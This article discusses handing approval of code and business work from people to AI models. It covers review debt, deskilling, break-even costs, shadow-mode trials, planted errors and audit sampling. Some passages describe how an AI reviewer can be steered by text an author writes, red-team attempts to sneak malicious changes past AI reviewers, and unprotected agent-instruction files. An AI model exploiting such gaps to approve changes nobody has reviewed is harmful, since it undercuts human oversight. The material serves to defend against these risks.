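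Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, objects that people can't own software without understanding it and can't hand that understanding over to AI. Ewerlöf allows exceptions for prototypes and for programs that people write for their own use. Martian Software's *AI-Written Code Is Still Your Code. Are You OK With That?* explains that the problem seems new because writing code used to force programmers to understand it. Companies got that understanding without extra work, but now it takes a separate step that a hurried team can skip.

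Other practitioners think people never understood the code so thoroughly. On DevOps Paradox's *AI Writes the Code. Who Understands It?* (2026), Viktor Farcic argues that people read every line only because they could. Farcic spends most review time on interfaces, where one part of a program connects to another or to the user, because a well-built interface shows that the author understood the problem. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, goes further, describing a project whose rule was that its owner would not read any of the code. Martin concedes that this isn't safe yet, and relies on tests, guardrails and monitoring instead.

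None of these writers offers a measurement. The obvious one would compare how long teams take to repair faults in code that somebody had read and in code that nobody had. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month and reading each takes 20 minutes, for a total of 333 hours. If 20 changes cause faults and having a reader saves five hours on each repair, reading saves 100 hours, so it isn't worth reading everything just to speed up repairs. But if a tenth of the changes touch payments and half of the faults occur there, reading only those changes would take 33 hours and save 50.

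### Who pays for the missing explanation

Agarwal and colleagues call the gap between what a team's code does and what the team understands of it "comprehension debt". For their July 2026 study, they collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads and used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100. They used those claims to build a diagram of 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. In their account, a large volume of polished code makes people review less deeply. Shallow review adds to the debt, which makes the code harder to maintain and the next review harder to do well. The debt can grow even when reviewers are attentive, if they look only at the purpose and architecture of a change and leave the details to a model.

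All of this is argument, and Agarwal and colleagues describe the theory as proposed, not validated. People who write about AI and code review tend to have strong opinions or something to sell, and a model may have written some of the posts. The study's strength is that it turns complaints into testable claims.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, an October 2026 paper, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They didn't reject such changes on principle, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond passing tests, and somebody who would still be responsible after the merge. The paper calls the absence of these things "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to supply whatever the pull request's author left out.

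About 78% of survey respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Three-quarters reported at least a moderate change in what they expected from communication with authors. These are impressions. Recruiters also found almost 3,900 email addresses and posted on LinkedIn, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer.

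An AI approver would relieve these reviewers, but it wouldn't supply the missing reason for a change. If nobody has to explain the refund calculation before it merges, the person who repairs it later will have to work out the reason for it, probably at a worse time. Some open-source projects have made rules to prevent this. The survey paper cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

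### Losing the skill to judge

A company that uses AI approval usually keeps some people for the difficult cases, and those people need to be able to judge them. The best measurement of whether that ability fades comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced a system that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

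That is a fall of about a fifth within months, in people who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth on video also differs from judging a contract or a price page. Still, the result is a warning for any company that plans to have people take over when the model is unavailable.

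*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, Anthropic, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on beginners, in which 52 developers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, they averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill a reviewer needs most. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who just had it write the code. The experiment covered a single short session, so it can't show what happens over a career.

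Neither study tested people who had stopped reviewing work. The practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study expect a loop in which juniors write less code and get less thorough comments from colleagues, and so become weaker reviewers themselves. Some also say that reading AI-written code makes them better at spotting subtle bugs, which would counter this effect as long as they keep reading it. A related study they cite, by Yu and colleagues, found that individual reviewers of agent-written code approved more and commented less over time. The reviewers may have been losing concentration, or the agents may have been getting better.

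Juniors also learn from comments on their own work. A comment like "we tried this in 2023 and the Brazilian bank rejected every payment" teaches them something that a corrected line of code does not. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, respondents described offering less mentoring when they couldn't see that a person stood behind the work. If he ignores the future, Farcic would rather spend money on agents for an existing senior engineer than on a new junior, but he notes that companies will still need senior engineers later. His co-host, Darin Pope, suggests that juniors spend about two days in every five validating work. AI approval removes much of that practice unless the company deliberately keeps some.

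### Refusing a project that breaks no rule

Suppose a bank's marketing team wants to send loan offers to customers whose salaries have stopped arriving. The campaign is legal where the bank operates, the interest rate is correct and the disclosures are complete. A brand manager might still refuse to approve it because the bank would be selling debt to people who had just lost their jobs. A model that checks only accuracy and disclosures would approve the campaign.

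The bank could add a question to the rubric about whether the campaign is a good idea, and a capable model might well give the same answer as the brand manager. But the marketing team can reword the brief until it passes, as a product team could with Meta's questionnaire, or ask whoever controls the policy to make the question advisory. The manager risks her standing with her colleagues when she refuses, so her superiors have reason to think she means it. A model's objection carries no such risk, and a busy team may dismiss it as another false alarm.

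A person's refusal to sign doesn't always stop a project. In 1986, Allan McDonald, an engineer who managed the booster rocket programme at Morton Thiokol, refused to sign the company's recommendation to launch the space shuttle Challenger in freezing weather the next day. His superior signed it instead, and seven astronauts died. McDonald then told the presidential commission what had happened, despite pressure from his employer, and his refusal helped to expose how the company had reached its decision.

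No study shows how often approvers stop lawful and accurate projects, or how often they are right to. Some refuse good ideas out of caution or to protect their own department, and losing those refusals would help the company. A company can roughly estimate how often its approvers stop such projects by sorting a year's rejections into those based on an error and those based on an objection to the project itself. If almost all the objections to projects came before the work was finished, as when Claude Code's users reject plans, the final sign-off may not be the stage where the company most needs someone who can say no.

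## Deciding what to hand over and testing the approver

A company can find out most of what it would lose before it removes any human approvers. It runs the model alongside the people who now approve the work, tests both on items with known errors, and first hands over work where mistakes are easy to undo. Afterwards it keeps checking a sample of the model's approvals, and it returns the work to people if it finds too many errors.

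### List what the present sign-off does

The company starts with a month of approvals from one queue, such as changes to a retailer's website. For each item, the approver notes whether they found an error, added a fact, asked a question, objected to the change itself or approved it without reading. Their manager compares the notes with the review comments, because people tend to overrate their own diligence. A specialist then rereads a random sample of approved items to estimate how many errors the approvers miss.

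The company should reassign each job the human approver did, or record that it has chosen to give that job up. For the $32 subscription price, a fixed rule can compare the page with the price list, and the sales team can add its promise to German customers to a list of exceptions that the model reads. A named page owner can answer for mistakes, and a weekly summary can show the product manager which prices changed. Work that legally needs a person's approval, such as most retail communications at American brokerage firms, stays with people.

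### Work out the break-even

Suppose a human review costs $40 and an escaped error costs $20,000. Removing the review pays only if the number of extra escaped errors per item is below

40 ÷ 20,000 = 0.002

or one per 500 items. Errors that would have escaped anyway don't count. If 20 of every 1,000 items are faulty and the reviewer catches 10 of them, a model that catches 8 adds two escapes per 1,000 items, which is exactly the break-even.

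The saving also depends on what the model costs. If its review costs $20, which is within the range Anthropic gives for its code reviewer, the company saves only $20 an item and can afford one extra escape per 1,000 items. A company that already pays for the model as an adviser saves the full $40 by dropping the person, but it misses every problem that only the person would have caught.

The break-even also varies with the work. It is one extra missed error in 10 items if an error costs $400, and one in 50,000 if it costs $2 million, so a single figure for the whole company is of little use.

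Even an accurate average error rate can mislead when one fault can affect many items. Suppose a company approves 100,000 items a year, and its tests show that the model lets through one more bad item per 1,000 than human reviewers do. The company saves $4 million on reviews and loses $2 million to the extra errors, so it gains $2 million. But suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that the model accepts the same fault in 5,000 items, perhaps because it learned a tax rule that has since changed. Those errors would cost $100 million, or an average of $5 million a year. The company would then lose an average of $3 million a year, even though it would still record a $2 million gain in 19 years out of 20.

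A daily limit on approvals reduces the number of faulty items a model can approve before somebody notices. Adams and colleagues report that Meta limits each of its AI coding tasks to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, with higher limits for tasks that have a good safety record. If a model can approve 500 items a day and somebody notices a fault within two days, at most 1,000 faulty items get through.

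The average also fails when a single loss could ruin the company. Suppose dropping a $40 review adds a one-in-a-million chance per item of a $20 million loss. The added risk averages $20 an item, so dropping the review appears to save $20 an item. But one such loss would bankrupt a company with $5 million in reserves, and at 100,000 items a year, the company would have about a 63% chance of one within ten years. Serious injuries don't belong in this calculation, because the people who get hurt don't share in the savings.

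### Sort the work by harm and reversibility

| Risk tier | Examples | Who approves at first |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and quick to undo | Help-page wording, internal reports | Model, after testing |
| Costly, but the company can limit the damage | Prices, discount emails | Person, with the model in shadow mode |
| Ruinous or impossible to undo | Large payments, health claims, deletion of customer data | Person, with the model as adviser |

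A company can sometimes make work safer to hand over by releasing it in stages. If it sends a discount email to 300 customers and waits two hours before sending it to the other 29,700, a wrong discount costs about a hundredth as much, provided somebody is watching the orders.

The tiers should depend as far as possible on facts a program can read, such as which files changed or how much money is involved. In a critique of Claude Approvals, the engineer Daine Mawer (2026) argues that a model's risk rating should be able to add reviewers but never remove them. Wrongly rating a change as risky wastes a few minutes of a colleague's time, but a change wrongly rated as routine gets no human review. Anthropic warns in its documentation, which Mawer quotes, that text written by a change's author "can steer a classifier's answer".

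Meta and the Claude Code team both use models to reduce human review. Mawer's rule would leave more work with people than either of them does, and it is a sensible starting point for a company without their test systems. The company can later relax the rule for one kind of work at a time.

The files that control the approver belong in the highest tier. According to Mawer, Claude Approvals always asks for human review of changes to its policy file and a few others, but it doesn't automatically protect the files that instruct coding agents or configure automated tests. Under one of Anthropic's starter policies, an author could change those files and merge the change once Claude's review passed, without a colleague looking at it.

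### Run the model in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the model reviews the same live items as the people, and the company records the model's decisions without acting on them. The company freezes the model version, instructions and reference material before the test starts. An expert then examines the cases where the model and the people disagreed, without knowing which decision came from the model.

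Scoring a model by how often it agrees with human reviewers can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose 100 of 2,000 items are faulty, and the reviewers stop 50 of those and no sound ones. A model that approves everything agrees with the reviewers 97.5% of the time. A much better model stops 80 of the faulty items, including 40 that the reviewers stopped, and wrongly stops 60 sound ones. It agrees with the reviewers only 94.5% of the time. Testing a model against past approvals has the same flaw, because it counts every error the reviewers missed as a correct approval.

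The expert would find the better model's 40 additional catches by reading the 110 disagreements. But the 1,850 items that both the model and the reviewers approved include ten errors, so the expert has to read a sample of those items too.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how a weak checker can still get a high score. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions. But about 81% of those answers were correct, so a judge that accepted all of them would have scored nearly as well.

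The reviewers should decide before they see the model's verdict, or the comparison will partly measure how much they trust the model. Some trials don't ensure this. In the observe mode of Claude Approvals, the model can't approve anything, but Anthropic says it posts a comment with its reasons on the pull request. New AI reviewers at Anthropic also post comments for people to approve "until trust is earned", according to Clinton. That is a good way to find out whether the comments are useful, but to find out what each checker catches alone, a team could run the model on changes that people have just finished reviewing.

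A trial can also disturb the process it is supposed to observe. *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* (ryanvale, 2026) points out that adding a policy file, even in observe mode, usually stops Anthropic's automatic code review on pull requests whose files all fall under the policy. A team can keep those reviews by requesting them in the policy. The observe-mode check normally ends with a neutral result, which GitHub treats as a pass, so a team might see a passing check on a change that no model had reviewed. cubic says its shadow mode never submits a real approval, but a buyer should still confirm that existing checks keep running.

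The trial should run until it has included enough faulty items, however long that takes. If 2% of items are faulty, the company needs about 2,500 items to get 50 faulty ones, and more if it wants separate results for prices and disclosures.

### Plant known errors

The most serious errors may be too rare to turn up in a trial, so the company plants some. It copies real items, adds faults to some of the copies, and puts them all in the normal queue, blocked from publication. The other copies should stay sound, because otherwise a model that rejects everything would get a perfect score. Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not which items are planted.

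Good errors for testing the approver come from the company's records of mistakes that reviewers caught and mistakes that reached customers. Errors made by the model that currently produces the work are especially useful, since a similar checking model may be more likely to accept them. The checking model must not have access to the incident reports that describe these errors.

A hundred planted errors give a useful estimate of the model's overall miss rate. If the model misses 20 of them, its true miss rate is probably between 13% and 29%. Ten errors of one type give a much less precise estimate for that type. A model that catches 8 of 10 missing disclosures could have a true catch rate for them anywhere from about 50% to 94%, so the company should plant at least 50 errors of any type that could do serious harm.

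Clinton says that Anthropic's security team also tries to get malicious changes past its new AI reviewers. These attacks test whether someone can manipulate the model into approving a change, which a company can't learn by planting ordinary errors to see if the model catches them. A company whose model reads invoices or customers' messages needs both tests, because outsiders write part of what the model reads.

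### Hand over the lowest tier

At first, the model should approve only one kind of low-risk work. At Meta, each AI coding task qualifies separately for AI approval, based on its own record, so two tasks that make identical edits can be treated differently. A task must have gone 60 days without an incident, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and merged a minimum number of changes. The minimum matters because a task that has merged only three changes will almost certainly have a clean record.

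Companies can use a few settings to limit what they hand over to AI. GitHub lets administrators choose which files Copilot may approve, and it cancels Copilot's approval if someone adds new changes. In its guide for engineering teams, Anthropic advises companies to require approval from a code owner, a person responsible for the code being changed, so that a bot's approval can't replace that person's.

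To learn whether the model does as well as people, the company should send a random 10% of the tier to people and the rest to the model. At 4,000 items a month and $40 per human review, this costs $16,000 a month, and it also keeps the reviewers in practice. Without random assignment, the model may get easier work, as probably happened at Intercom. If the company can't assign work at random, it should at least compare items of the same type and size from the same month.

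Revert rates are a poor measure even in a random comparison. They miss faults that a team fixes in other ways and, as Adams and colleagues point out, include sound changes that a team reverts as a precaution. A better method is for an auditor to read random samples from both groups, without knowing who approved what, and count the errors.

### Sample the model's approvals

Suppose an auditor reads *n* randomly chosen approvals and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, and for samples of more than about 30 it is close to

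3 ÷ *n*

If the auditor finds no errors in 600 samples, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%. If the auditor finds one error, the upper bound rises to about 0.8%.

The bound of 3 ÷ *n* on the error rate after *n* clean samples assumes that the auditor recognises every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. An auditor who finds only half of the errors sees an error rate of 1% as 0.5%. If the auditor finds a fraction *r* of errors, the bound is 3 ÷ (*rn*), which is 1% for 600 clean samples when *r* is 50%.

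The auditor's recall is also an estimate. If the auditor found 10 of 20 planted errors in a test, the true recall could plausibly be as low as 30%, and the bound would then be 1.7%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) adds that such a test is valid only if its items resemble the real work. For example, an auditor who finds most spelling mistakes may still miss most unsupported health claims.

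The table combines the sample sizes with the break-even calculation for a $40 review.

| Cost of one escaped error | Break-even rate | Clean samples needed, perfect auditor | Clean samples needed, auditor who finds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 60 |
| $20,000 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| $2 million | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |

These sample sizes are cautious because they are based on every error the model lets through, including those a person would also have missed. At $40 each, 3,000 audits cost $120,000, which a company can afford if it saves that much every month. But 300,000 audits would cost $12 million, which no ordinary company could afford. Such a company therefore can't use sampling to show that the model is safe enough for work where one error costs $2 million, which is a good reason to keep a person approving the highest tier.

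Sampling detects widespread faults much faster than rare ones. If a model update causes errors in 10% of approvals, an auditor who reads 20 a day and recognises the fault has an 88% chance of finding at least one on the first day. If the fault affects one approval in 1,000, the chance is 2%. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, so the auditor should spread the sample across campaigns and authors.

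Clinton says that people at Anthropic review a sample of automated approvals weighted towards higher-risk changes. The weighting finds more errors per hour of review, but the company has to correct for it when calculating an overall error rate. Suppose 400 of 4,000 approvals are higher-risk. An auditor reads 200 of these and finds 10 errors, then reads 200 of the other 3,600 and finds 2. The raw error rate is 12 in 400, or 3%, but the estimated rate across all approvals is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.4%.

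A company can also form these groups from the model's stated confidence, even when that confidence is unreliable as a probability. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.5's answers with 200 human checks. Their estimate of accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when they checked the same number of answers from each confidence group, and by 2.5 when they sampled each group in proportion to its size. Proportional sampling suits a company that wants to know the overall error rate. If the company mainly wants to find and fix errors, extra checks on risky items are more useful.

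### Why a similar model makes a poor auditor

An auditor reads only what the approver has already passed, so it can find only errors that the approver missed. Suppose the approver and an auditing model from the same family each miss 20% of errors, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. By the joint-miss formula, the auditor also misses 60% of the errors that got past the approver. Its recall in the audit is therefore 40%, not the 80% the company measured when it tested the auditor on ordinary errors. If the auditor found no errors in 600 samples, the company would believe that the error rate was below 0.6%, when it could only conclude that the rate was below 1.25%. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of overstatement when one model graded another.

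Adding more models helps less than it seems, because they share many errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels in product catalogues, and together these were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Three models from different families were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

The panel in *SynthAVE* was still useful. An expert reread 300 labels on which the panel was divided but its majority agreed with the existing label, and rejected 4% of them. The expert also reread 100 labels on which the panel was unanimous, and rejected none. By the calculation above, up to 3% of the unanimous labels could still be wrong, and the company could rule out a higher rate only because the expert had checked those 100.

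It is possible to correct a model auditor's results for its known mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with a set of items that both people and the model have judged. In terms of errors, the corrected rate is

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the auditor flags 3% of approvals, and tests show that it flags 60% of faulty items and 2% of sound ones. The corrected error rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.58, or 1.7%. If the false-alarm rate is actually 2.5%, the corrected rate falls to 0.9%. The company therefore needs many human judgments to estimate the auditor's own error rates precisely. Choi and colleagues found that this approach saved human work for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on a text benchmark, and for none on a benchmark with images, even under favourable assumptions.

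A model auditor is better used to search for suspicious approvals. It can read all 4,000 approvals and pass the 50 most doubtful to a person, while people read a separate random sample to measure the error rate.

### Decide in advance what returns the work to people

The company should set the error limit before the handover and name someone who can enforce it, because managers who have already counted the savings will find reasons to excuse a bad result. For example, it could return a tier to human approvers if an auditor finds at least three errors in 600 approvals. If the true error rate is 0.1%, a perfect auditor would trigger this rule about 2% of the time. If the true rate is 1%, a perfect auditor would trigger it about 94% of the time, but one who finds half of the errors would trigger it only about 58% of the time.

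Some events should stop AI approval even if they happen only once, such as a missed defect that injures somebody or a faulty approval of a type that should never have reached the model. Adams and colleagues report that Meta can pause automation for a type of change after it causes an incident, and that it permanently blocks some tasks that have caused one. Wang writes that if reverts or incidents rose for the Claude Code team, it would mean "we haven't saved human time, we've only moved it".

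The rule for returning work to people works only if the company still has people to do it. A company that has reassigned all its reviewers will be reluctant to use the rule. The random 10% of items that people still approve keeps a small team ready. The company also needs to decide what to do about items the model has already approved. If the model misread a refund rule, somebody has to search the earlier approvals for the error and repay the affected customers.

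### What people should still read

People should review work where their judgment changes the result. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than permission requests, so a company might ask a person to approve the brief for a campaign and let a model check the 60 advertisements made from it. People should also review changes to the approval policy, the items the model escalates and the audit sample. Every month or so, they should read a batch of approvals together to look for harm that builds up across them.

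For code, Anthropic's guide suggests that people consider whether a change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable. A reviewer can't judge the risk from a model's summary that omits it, so the reviewer needs easy access to the original work and enough time to read it.

People pay less attention when there is almost nothing to find. In a laboratory experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If one in 500 approvals is faulty, a reviewer who reads 40 a day will encounter an error about once every two and a half working weeks.

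Planting a known error in one of every 50 items would give that reviewer something to find on most days. Airport screening software does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Reviewers should learn straight away whether they caught the error, and managers should use the results mainly to adjust workloads, because reviewers who fear punishment may start rejecting sound work. Shorter sessions may also help, since participants in Anthropic's 1,053-person test caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

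### Records and regulators' guidance

The record of each approval should include the item itself, the model's stated reasons, and the model version, instructions and documents that an auditor will want. Clinton says Anthropic logs every automated approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and sends the log to its security monitoring system. The stated reasons may not be the real cause of the decision, but the rest of the record lets the company repeat the check and see whether the model would make the same mistake again.

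Banks have received the most recent guidance, though much of it leaves the details to them. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on managing model risk, and the new version excludes generative and agentic AI (Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*). *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) explains that regulators consider the technology too fast-moving for definitive guidance, but that banks still have to manage its risks. Regulatory Council advises auditors to establish which decisions each AI tool influences, whose data it uses and who approved it.

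In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). It covers systems the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", which can include ordinary business tools for credit decisions or fraud detection. The framework addresses human oversight, testing, performance monitoring, audit records and independent challenge, and includes an example of risk tiers. According to Newsroom America, it doesn't create new expectations for banks.

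State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have similar material. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. A bank that keeps its shadow-mode results, planted-error tests and audit samples will have much of the evidence an examiner is likely to request.

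### Retest when the model changes

A new model version is in effect a new approver. The 600 clean samples came from the old version, so the company has to start counting again. An upgrade can change how a model behaves, as happened with Anthropic's incident agent, and newer models don't always find more errors.

The company should first run both versions on the same planted errors and compare the results item by item. Suppose the old version missed 20 of 200 errors and the new one missed 18. The new version did slightly better overall, but it may have caught 14 of the errors the old one missed and missed 12 that the old one caught. If most of those 12 are missing fees on loan pages, a bank should keep using the old version for loan pages or return them to people. After this test, the new version can run in shadow mode while the old one continues to approve.

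The approver also needs retesting after other changes, including new instructions, a different reporting threshold, new reference documents or a new maker. A new maker is easy to overlook because the approver stays the same, but it may introduce kinds of errors the approver has never been tested on. The amount of retesting can depend on the change. A corrected phone number in the instructions needs a few test items, while a new maker needs a full set and a period in shadow mode.

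A company that can't keep the model on a fixed version should test it with 50 planted errors every week and investigate any sharp drop in the number caught. It should also keep some test errors hidden from the people who write the model's instructions. Otherwise they will keep adjusting the instructions until the model passes the test, and the score will rise even if the model gets no better at finding new errors.
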